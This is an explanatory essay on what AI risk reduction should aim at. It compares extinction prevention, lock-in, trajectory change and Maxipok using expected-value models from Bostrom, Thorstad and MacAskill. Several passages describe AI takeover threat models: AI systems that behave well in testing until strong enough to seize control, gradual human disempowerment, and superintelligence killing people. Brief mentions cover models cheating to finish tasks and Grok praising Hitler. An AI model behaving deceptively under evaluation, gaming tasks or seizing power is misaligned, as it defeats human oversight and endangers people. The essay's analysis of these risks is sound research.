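# What AI risk reduction should aim at: avoiding catastrophe, preventing lock-in and improving the long-term future

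## The question and the terms it uses

AI risk reduction is work that lowers the chance of advanced artificial intelligence causing great and lasting harm. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, law and diplomacy, and defence against particular dangers that AI may make worse, such as engineered diseases. People who do this work mostly agree that the danger is serious, but they disagree about what the work should aim to achieve. Some want to prevent human extinction or the loss of human control to machines. Others worry more that a few people or one set of values will become permanently dominant. Others want to make the future far better than it would otherwise be. Still others give priority to people alive today or to preventing extreme suffering.

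Suppose a funder can pay for one very capable person, who would do well in any of four jobs. The person could do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They could work on stopping anyone from using AI to seize power. They could work in biosecurity, which protects people and other living things from harmful germs and toxins. Or they could work out what legal rights to give digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences and interests. The funder's advisers have read the same forecasts and give the same odds for every danger, but they recommend different jobs. An adviser who counts deaths among people now living may recommend biosecurity. One who thinks mostly about the next million years may recommend alignment. One who cares above all that nobody rules without consent may recommend preventing a seizure of power. One who gives a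 digital mind the same moral weight as a person, and expects there to be a great many digital minds, may recommend the work on their rights.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who founded the Oxford research group Forethought, asked people at the Existential Security Summit nearly the same question in February 2026. He reported the answers in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). Together, the respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first out of nine areas, misaligned power-seeking AI second, biological risk fifth, and the wellbeing and rights of AI systems seventh. Only sixteen people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably self-selected. The combined ranking also doesn't show how much they disagreed, or whether they disagreed about the facts or about what they wanted.

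### The technology

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or beats people at nearly every mental task, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. A system would come close if it could keep a firm's accounts, write its software and plan its advertising as well as the staff do, and could also pick up most other office work. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays. Researchers disagree on the exact standard. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), ask whether a system has the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, which they measure with tests that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human thinking is not really general either, and favours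 measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The exact definition matters little to the argument about aims, so long as the systems can do most of the work that people's incomes and political influence now depend on.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms every human at essentially all cognitive tasks. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of a careers guide, illustrates this with the most capable person the reader knows, thinking sixty times faster and making instant copies of themselves, with each copy sharing whatever it learns.

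Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. 80,000 Hours describes a failure of alignment at Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025. Engineers told the chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Adolf Hitler, which nobody at the company wanted. Whose intentions count is a separate question. They may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. An AI that carries out a dictator's orders is aligned with the dictator, so the funder's alignment researcher could succeed completely without reducing the danger of a seizure of power.

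### What could go wrong, or change for good

Extinction is the death of all humans, leaving no descendants. A disease that killed 99 per cent of people would not be extinction. The condition about descendants matters because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, an impartial observer need not count it as a loss if our species evolved into another one, or was replaced by other beings just as intelligent and as able to feel.

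An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had, whether or not humans die out. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war after which a small, poor population survives but never regains advanced technology. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a superintelligent AI that takes control and makes the future nearly worthless, but conserves some humans much as humans conserve giant pandas. Humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill thinks that if a biological disaster killed every human, technologically capable life would probably evolve again while the Earth was still habitable.

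The term "existential catastrophe" also carries a value judgement. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad. A view that adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives implies that it would be. The answer is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a view that gives strong priority to relieving suffering may not condemn extinction at all. So two people can predict the same event but disagree about whether to call it an existential catastrophe.

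AI takeover happens when AI systems with goals of their own gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. In the usual scenario, the systems behave well in testing until they are strong enough to take control, then do so quickly. Disempowerment is a broader term that covers any case where humanity as a whole loses the ability to steer its future, whether suddenly or gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradual version. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, and no longer by taxes on its citizens' labour, has little reason to listen to its citizens. People might even stay rich for a while as their share of influence shrinks.

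People disagree about how often disempowerment would end in extinction. In the discussion under Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill said that if humans were disempowered, the chance of the species surviving the century would be more than half and perhaps 80 per cent or more, because keeping some humans alive would take almost none of the AI systems' resources. Tristan Katz, another commenter, found the arguments that extinction is the most likely result quite compelling, though neither of them has data to go on.

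Lock-in means that a set of values, an institution or a distribution of power becomes effectively permanent. *What is lock-in?* collects definitions that vary in breadth. One covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. Another, from the physicist Jess Riedel, describes a world with a single AGI decision-maker at the top whose values never change. The funder's fourth job provides an example that fits the broader definition. Governments might sign a world treaty that classes digital minds as property before anyone has settled whether such minds can suffer, and then have AI systems enforce it so thoroughly that repeal becomes impossible.

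A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. One example would be getting that treaty to protect digital minds when it would otherwise have made them property. Some authors use the phrase more widely. The entry *Trajectory change*, for example, treats preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case and the loss of a well-loved dolphin species as a very small one. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing aims, because it separates making a good future more likely from making it better.

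### Weighing one job against another

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly in choosing what to do now, and strong longtermism says they matter most. 80,000 Hours begins with the example of a child stepping on broken glass that someone left in a forest. The injury seems no less bad if it happens a hundred years later. With one generation per century and 100 million habitable years, a million generations could follow this one, so anything that reliably affects them all is very large in scale. Much of this argument depends on whether actions can reliably affect those generations, which longtermists debate among themselves as much as with their critics.

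To compare uncertain outcomes, most of these writers use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. MacAskill (2025) gives an illustration in *Introducing Better Futures*, using figures he says are close to his own views. In his example, the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future is 80 per cent, and the future in that case is worth 10 per cent as much as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best.

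*Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that splits any improvement on such a figure into two parts. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens and K the expected value of the future if none does, counting catastrophe as zero. Write P₀ and K₀ for the case where the funder's money goes to waste, and P₁ and K₁ for the case where the new person gets to work. The gain in expected value is

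(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the *existential impact* of the hire and the second is the *trajectory impact*. On MacAskill's figures, an alignment researcher who raised P from 80 to 81 per cent would add 0.01 × 0.1, or a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. A specialist in digital rights who left P unchanged and raised K from 10 to 10.125 per cent would add 0.8 × 0.00125, which is also a thousandth. Raising P by one percentage point therefore adds as much value as raising K by an eighth of a point. No single person is likely to change either number that much, but the ratio is the same for smaller changes. Someone who expects a better future than MacAskill does, or thinks survival is less likely, will get a different ratio. The calculation also leaves out how hard it is to change either number.

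Funders in this field commonly rank problems by scale (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it gets) and tractability (how much extra work would achieve). In biosecurity, for example, 80,000 Hours thinks the scale is large because an engineered pandemic could kill over 90 per cent of the population. It bases its view of neglectedness on philanthropic spending, which it puts at about $1 billion a year for pandemic prevention, against $6–10 billion for climate change. As evidence of tractability, it points to measures that engineers already understand, such as sequencing the genetic material in waste water for early warning and stockpiling protective equipment. The adviser's values mainly affect the assessment of scale. If only people alive today count, a pandemic that kills nine in ten is almost as bad as one that kills everybody, but a longtermist may care far more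 about whether the last tenth survives.

### Final aim, working target and public message

"The goal" of AI risk reduction can mean three things. A *final aim* is what someone thinks makes an outcome good. A *working target* is what they try to bring about because it serves that aim, and a *public message* is what they say to win support. A researcher might want a long and happy future for all sentient beings, work on a method for detecting when a model lies, and tell legislators that AI could kill their constituents. She can do all this honestly if she believes what she tells the legislators. But an observer who mistook her public message for her final aim would misjudge what she would do if the danger to life receded.

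People with different aims often share a target. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI and other large-scale risks, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It has more than 71,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of their reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cites the chance of human extinction. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls smarter-than-human machines immoral as well as dangerous, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that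 grooms children and sells advertisements. These are public messages for a press release, so they are only weak evidence of anyone's final aim. But the signatories also include the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, who are unlikely to describe a good society in the same way.

Hutchinson and MacAskill, by contrast, both care about the value of the very long-term future but lean towards different targets. Hutchinson suspects that most deliberate changes to the world fade within centuries, whereas extinction does not. She therefore leans towards preventing extinction, though she is unsure how far to trust this intuition and now gives other risks somewhat more weight than she used to. MacAskill thinks there is a less than 1 per cent chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He thinks there is a more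 than 50 per cent chance that an event by then meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though he thinks the share of such effects anyone could predict is smaller. They disagree about how the world works, and evidence on how long institutions and values last could in principle narrow the disagreement.

Which message wins the most support is a separate empirical question, and people who know the field give opposite answers. At the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant named Oscar D argued that a broader coalition will work to prevent extinction than to improve the long-term trajectory. That would make extinction work more tractable and leave work on values more neglected, so a cause's popularity is a reason both for and against adding another person to it. MacAskill accepted the framing. A year later, Hutchinson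 thought many people find extreme concentration of power more plausible than extinction, and she worried that this gives campaigners an unconscious motive to stress that risk.

### The aims in dispute

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to shape the field's early thinking, argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four" for a utilitarian who sums welfare across all time. He later turned this idea into a rule of thumb called Maxipok.

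MacAskill wants the effort spent on improving futures in which humanity survives to be comparable to the effort spent on ensuring survival. He thinks humanity is fairly likely to survive this century but unlikely to reach a near-best future by default, so he believes most of the possible gain lies in making the future better if we survive. He does not know how tractable this work is, so he does not rank it above ensuring survival.

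Preventing harmful lock-in is a more specific aim. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues for it, suggesting that people could postpone irreversible decisions or try to ensure they are made well. This aim also covers worries about who ends up in charge. 80,000 Hours lists the use of AI by dictators and others to concentrate power among the world's most pressing problems, alongside the loss of control over AI itself. Kulveit and colleagues want to protect ordinary people's influence even where nobody is trying to seize power.

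MacAskill also proposes aiming at an intermediate state of society, which he calls viatopia. From there, people could reach a very good future without having decided in advance what it looks like. He suggests that such a society would face very little existential risk, preserve many moral views and make its major decisions thoughtfully.

The case for protecting people alive today doesn't depend on claims about distant generations. Russell's defence of the petition rests only on the claim that a technology with a significant chance of causing extinction should first meet adequate safety requirements. MacAskill grants that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

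S-risks are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far, and they concern people who give priority to preventing extreme suffering. MacAskill allows that s-risks might deserve first priority, depending on one's values and on what can be done about them. Matthew Rendall, replying to Hutchinson, wrote that someone who gives more weight to avoiding suffering than to promoting happiness will worry less about extinction and more about dystopias, which would change the funder's ranking.

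## Avoiding existential catastrophe

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. For example, he described a car theft as a personal loss that the owner gets over, and a genocide as a local one from which the people it destroys never recover. He used the term "existential risk" for dangers that threaten all of humankind and from which it could not recover. He defined these as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses his 2013 wording, which adds that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for desirable development.

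The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Such a catastrophe could leave a world without humans, a world with humans but no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

On either definition, an existential catastrophe could happen without killing anyone. In one of Bostrom's cases, a religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world, makes revolt impossible through surveillance or mind control, and stops technological progress for good. He also includes a world where the necessary technology proves too hard to build. He accepts the odd consequence that a civilisation that gave up advanced technology for ever in order to be safe would have brought an existential catastrophe on itself.

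Extinction can also happen without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom expects any civilisation to run out of usable resources eventually, however well things go. He doesn't count this as a catastrophe, since humanity would by then have realised a good part of its potential. Humans might also be replaced by something else. Convergence Analysis' post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord explaining that his definition isn't meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. If we somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, Ord wants the word "humanity" to include them. A world of thoughtful digital minds could then fulfil humanity's potential with no humans left in it, which makes it harder to say what an AI takeover would destroy.

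### Astronomical waste and Maxipok

Bostrom's best-known argument for reducing existential risk begins with the potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gave an estimate based on 10¹⁰ biological humans per star, which still comes to more than ten trillion lives per second.

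Bostrom concluded from these figures that someone who adds up welfare across all time should care far more about whether humanity ever settles the galaxies than about how soon, even though the figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. If a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of ever settling it by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that period, or ten million years. Bostrom says a one-point reduction in existential risk would justify a delay of more than ten million years. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the phrase, notes that Bostrom coined it for the value lost through delay, but writers now mostly use it for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion.

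The argument doesn't require strict utilitarianism. Bostrom thinks it also works for people who value friendship, character or beauty, as long as they don't value a good life less because many others exist or because it comes later. The conclusion holds even if they discount the future somewhat. It changes for people who care mainly about those already alive, since they also have a reason to want the benefits soon.

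Bostrom had already stated the practical lesson as a rule in 2002, a year before *Astronomical Waste*. The rule, Maxipok, is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He called it "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are other moral objectives besides preventing disaster. He meant it to help people prioritize when they might otherwise spread their efforts over projects that mainly make them feel good. He also distinguished it from the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so following that rule would mean acting as if extinction were coming and enjoying the time left.

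Under Maxipok, turning a mediocre surviving future into an excellent one counts for nothing. This matters little if nearly all okay futures are about equally good, as the claim called Dichotomy roughly implies. If they vary greatly, following the rule could lead the funder to spend money on the wrong priority.

### What the argument assumes

The case for putting this aim first holds only if the future could be vast and good, the risk is substantial now, and the benefit of reducing that risk would last.

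Ord points out that humanity is about two hundred thousand years old and that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. Settling other worlds could extend humanity's future to trillions of years. But the population over that time may be small. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that even a steady population of one billion, which Bostrom has called conservative, may be too high an estimate, because standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below that. Large numbers of digital minds would raise the estimate if they counted as people.

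Bostrom argues only briefly for the "good" part. He says that people commonly suppose present lives to be worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably make its members' lives worth living too. The second point doesn't establish that such a civilisation would do so. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Hutchinson's essay, called it "incredibly uncertain" whether reducing extinction risk has positive expected value.

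Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, collects several later estimates. Ord gives one in six for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction by the same date, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave 50 per cent for a collapse of civilisation, which is a less final event. These are personal judgements, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes may worry about them more than most people do. The estimates also go out of date. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen. Bostrom thought that even a 1 per cent chance of existential disaster would deserve very serious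 attention because so much is at stake.

### How long the benefit lasts

Hutchinson acknowledges that saving humanity this decade achieves much less if humanity dies out a few decades later. Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to show how much the value of saving humanity now depends on the risk in later centuries.

Suppose that every century humanity completes is worth the same amount, v. In every century there is the same risk, r, of extinction, after which there is no more value. The chance of getting through this century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

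v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The entire future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries, if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose an intervention removes all of this century's risk but doesn't change the risk in later centuries. Humanity is certain to get this century's v. At the end of the century, its prospects will be the same as ours today without the intervention, which are worth v(1 − r)/r. The new total is v + v(1 − r)/r, which is v more than before, whatever r is.

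The risk per century, r, affects the calculation in two ways that cancel out. If the risk is 20 per cent, removing it for this century raises the chance of survival by 20 points, but surviving is worth only 5v, where v is the value of a century, because later centuries are so dangerous. If the risk is 1 per cent, removing it raises the chance by one point, but surviving is worth 100v. Either way, removing the risk adds v. By the same reasoning, removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds fv. A project that removed one trillionth of the risk would add a trillionth of a century's value. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

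If we compare projects by how many percentage points of risk they remove, a high estimate of risk weakens the case for reducing it. Removing a tenth of a point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20 per cent per century and 0.5v when it is 0.2 per cent. In this model, the same reduction is worth a hundredth as much in the more dangerous world, though most people would expect it to be worth more there.

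The assumption that every century is worth the same looks too pessimistic, since later centuries might have more people living better lives. Thorstad therefore lets value grow. If it grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth a hundred times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 per cent per century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. It reaches an enormous value, about 50,000v, only when the risk is as low as 0.2 per cent per century. Even if value grew with the cube of time, as it might in a civilisation spreading steadily through space in every direction, the cut would be worth only about 60v at a risk of 20 per cent.

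On Bostrom's figures, the Sun alone could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, about a million billion times the number of people alive now. If civilisation could make a sudden leap to that population within a century or two, surviving long enough to reach it would be enormously valuable, even if civilisation lasted only a few centuries afterwards. This conclusion assumes very fast growth and counts simulated minds as people, and many readers will doubt one or the other.

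Thorstad also considers work that reduces risk in every future century at once. If the risk starts at 20 per cent per century, cutting it by 10 per cent in every century adds five-ninths of v, and cutting it by 90 per cent adds 45v. He doubts that anything people do now could have such an effect across distant centuries. Institutions founded today, or their successors, would have to last for millions of years.

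*Three mistakes* uses similar reasoning against a calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) then seems to save 10⁸ lives in expectation. But the future contains that many lives only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires the risk per century to be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent. Bostrom's reduction sounds tiny because he states it for the whole billion years, while anyone acting today mostly affects risk in the next century or so.

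This matters for the biosecurity job that the funder is considering. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1 per cent. On the most favourable of their three models, saving a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5. But they assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years and that the cut would apply throughout. When Thorstad adds a 20 per cent background risk per century from all causes and limits the cut to this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. These figures leave out the value of preventing smaller outbreaks, so they count against only the longtermist reason for funding biosecurity.

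### The time of perils

Defenders of the astronomical case usually reply that risk won't stay at its present level. They appeal to what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that humanity has recently acquired the means to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to manage them. According to the hypothesis, if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations in the universe might face such a period, and that some would perish in it.

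Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with risk r in each, and let S be the value of the safe world that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which can never exceed v. The second part can be very large. It is the extra chance of surviving this century (fr), multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period and by the value of the safe world. Thorstad calculates the total for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century until the dangerous period ends.

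| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the reply works if the dangerous period is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The other faces it for a year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

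Since the algebra is sound, the disagreement is about why risk would fall so far and so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and Ord lists virtues that a whole civilisation might acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. Greater unity would make governments care about the whole world's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But for a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, uniting with everyone else multiplies the number of people its government cares about by only twenty, and for India or China, which each have more than 15 per cent, by less than seven. He thinks risk needs to fall by orders of magnitude more. His calculation assumes that effort grows in proportion to the number of people a government represents, and that risk doesn't fall much faster than effort grows. If countries stopped preparing for war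 with one another, some dangers might fall by more than his calculation implies.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise mechanism. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose in a disaster, so they should put a growing share of labour and research into safety. In his model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety measures. Under a range of conditions, a society that divided its resources optimally would drive risk towards zero, though risk might rise for centuries first. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts that it fits the main dangers. Bioterrorism and rogue AI become more threatening as technology advances, even if consumption doesn't grow. Safety research can also create danger. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could be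 used to send one towards the Earth, and Ord himself thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. Countries also don't divide their resources optimally, since each would like the others to pay for safety measures that benefit everyone.

*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity that can manage the remaining risks. Thorstad says the question is too large for his paper, but this possibility matters most for AI risk reduction. Bostrom suggested part of it in 2002, when he wrote that a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up defences against other technologies. If that is right, the dangerous period could be very short. But a system powerful enough to suppress every other danger could also take over, and whoever controlled it could rule everyone else.

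People also often expect space settlement to make humanity safer, since a disaster on one planet would spare the others. Ben Millwood, another commenter on Hutchinson's essay, pointed out that if spreading out makes the species nearly immortal, it may do the same for the ideas and social structures that settlers take with them. Preventing extinction would then have lasting effects, but changing the settlers' values might too, so extinction would no longer stand out for its permanence.

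### Does an AI takeover end the future?

The models above treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. Bostrom's classification suggested that this treatment fits AI takeover badly. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence in two places. In the first, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. Even in this case, an intelligence that originated on Earth still exists. In the second, the superintelligence takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it, so the future realises only a narrow band of what was possible.

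MacAskill builds on this point in his comments under Hutchinson's essay. He puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at less than 1 per cent. His estimate is so low partly because he counts AI systems as able to make the journey, and he thinks AI goes on to settle space in essentially every scenario where it disempowers humanity. He also expects that intelligent life would probably evolve again after a biological disaster. He therefore describes AI safety as being about who guides the long-term future, since he expects there to be one either way. Another commenter, Jari, asked whether the estimate allowed for someone making mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things) before AGI arrived, and noted that the next 75 years might bring technologies that make destroying the world much easier.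 Neither of MacAskill's reasons would hold if an event sterilised the planet before any AI could look after itself.

MacAskill also expects humans to survive most AI takeovers, since AI systems could gain power without killing everybody and sparing people would take few resources. He estimates that civilisation now uses about one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on a small fraction of that. Even a weak motive in a few of the systems might therefore be enough to keep humans alive. Some might care slightly about humans or feel something like nostalgia. Others might have promised to protect people who helped them, or want human subjects for experiments. Under several of these motives, the survivors would not be well off.

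Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train modern AI systems without designing their goals in detail, and that a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly have goals nobody intended. They think very few such goals would be best served by keeping people healthy and free. In their view, a superintelligence could kill everyone without hatred, because it would have uses for the matter and energy that people depend on and a reason to stop humans from building a rival.

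On this view, it doesn't matter how little an AI system would have to give up to spare humanity, because a system that gives no weight to human survival won't give up even one part in ten trillion of its resources for it. Sparing humanity may also require more than MacAskill's fraction suggests. The Earth is a small part of the solar system, but the factories are there, so leaving it habitable could slow the early stages of expansion. However, MacAskill's argument needs only a few systems to care slightly about humans, and there could be a great many systems. Hutchinson's observations give this argument some support. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current models often work out what people want from a short, vague request, and when they pursue something else it tends to be recognisable, like cheating to finish a task. But a system can understand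 what people want without caring about it, and nobody has observed how a superintelligence would treat people it no longer needed.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, takes a position between these two in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which MacAskill calls probably the best thing written on the subject. Greenblatt separates deaths in the struggle for control from later deaths, caused when AI-run industry expands and makes the Earth uninhabitable. He expects a takeover to kill a large share of humanity, but thinks it more likely than not that some people would survive. An expected death toll like this averages very different outcomes. Linch, a forum user who mostly agreed with MacAskill, thought the actual share killed would probably be below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent, and found something like 35 per cent implausible once he thought through how a takeover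 would happen.

None of these estimates rests on much evidence. The disagreement between them matters if the aim is to keep today's population alive, because the difference between 5 and 95 per cent is billions of deaths. It may matter less to someone concerned with the next million years, since a few thousand humans in a reserve would have little influence over the rest of the galaxy.

### What an AI-run future could be worth

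Calling a takeover an existential catastrophe assumes that AI systems would make poor use of the future. One reason Bostrom gave to expect this is that a superintelligence with a faulty goal might fill space with machinery that nobody has any reason to want. He also warned that competition among digital minds could favour whatever is most productive, and that the most productive activities might involve no consciousness. The galaxy could then be full of industry but contain nobody for whom anything was good or bad. If the minds were conscious and suffered, that future could be worse than an empty galaxy.

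There are also reasons for hope, since AI systems might have rich and happy lives, and those trained on human writing might keep some of what people value. Ord's broad use of "humanity" would include such successors, but presumably only if they responded to moral reasons and moral argument, because he focuses on humans as the only beings we know of that do. A system that seized power and ignored every argument against doing so would be a poor candidate, although its distant descendants might be better ones.

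The inputs are hard to estimate, but their effect on the funder's choice is easy to calculate. If H is the expected value of a future that humans run, and A is the expected value of one that AI systems run after a takeover, then an alignment researcher who lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (H − A). With H at 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, as in MacAskill's illustration, and A at zero, she adds a thousandth of that best value. If A is 5 per cent, she adds half as much. If A is 10 per cent, she adds nothing in the long run, though she may still have saved a great many people from being killed or ruled against their will.

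A higher H makes preventing takeover more valuable, and H depends on which humans are in charge. Lucas Tucker asked MacAskill whether AI safety was therefore more about empowering the right people than about aligning any particular technology. A future built by an AI that obeys a cruel ruler could be worth less than one run by AIs that nobody controls.

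## Whether surviving futures are either very good or nearly worthless

Maxipok treats a surviving future under a cruel ruler as no worse than one under a wise government, as long as neither counts as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who works only on existential risk therefore has to believe that surviving futures differ very little in value, or that nobody can predictably affect which one we get. MacAskill and Guive Assadi examined this belief in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) and found no good grounds for it. They then summarised the argument in *Against Maxipok* (2026) for the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers defended Maxipok.

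### What an exclusive focus requires

The formula for splitting an action's impact into two parts shows what Maxipok leaves out. Write b for the baseline, in which the time or money goes to waste, and x for the action. With P again the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if none happens, the impact is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

Maxipok takes account only of the first term, the existential impact, and ignores the second, the trajectory impact.

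In a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to unite. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

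Suppose there are no other existential risks, and set the value of the future without the world government at 1. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05, so the total is −0.04. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe.

Adding other risks doesn't change the conclusion. With an unrelated 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, both impacts shrink by a fifth and the total is −0.032. But the conclusion does depend on the 1 and 5 per cent figures, which are invented. If the terrorists had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the world government would add 0.05 overall, despite the damage it did.

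Dichotomy is meant to rule out cases like this. Its precise version is about how much difference intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. It holds that possible futures form two tight clusters by this measure, one near zero and one at some high value, with very little probability between them, and that nothing we do can move the future outside these clusters. Bostrom's own statement, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, was milder. He said that thinking in terms of existential risk helps most when nearly all the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less when their value varies continuously.

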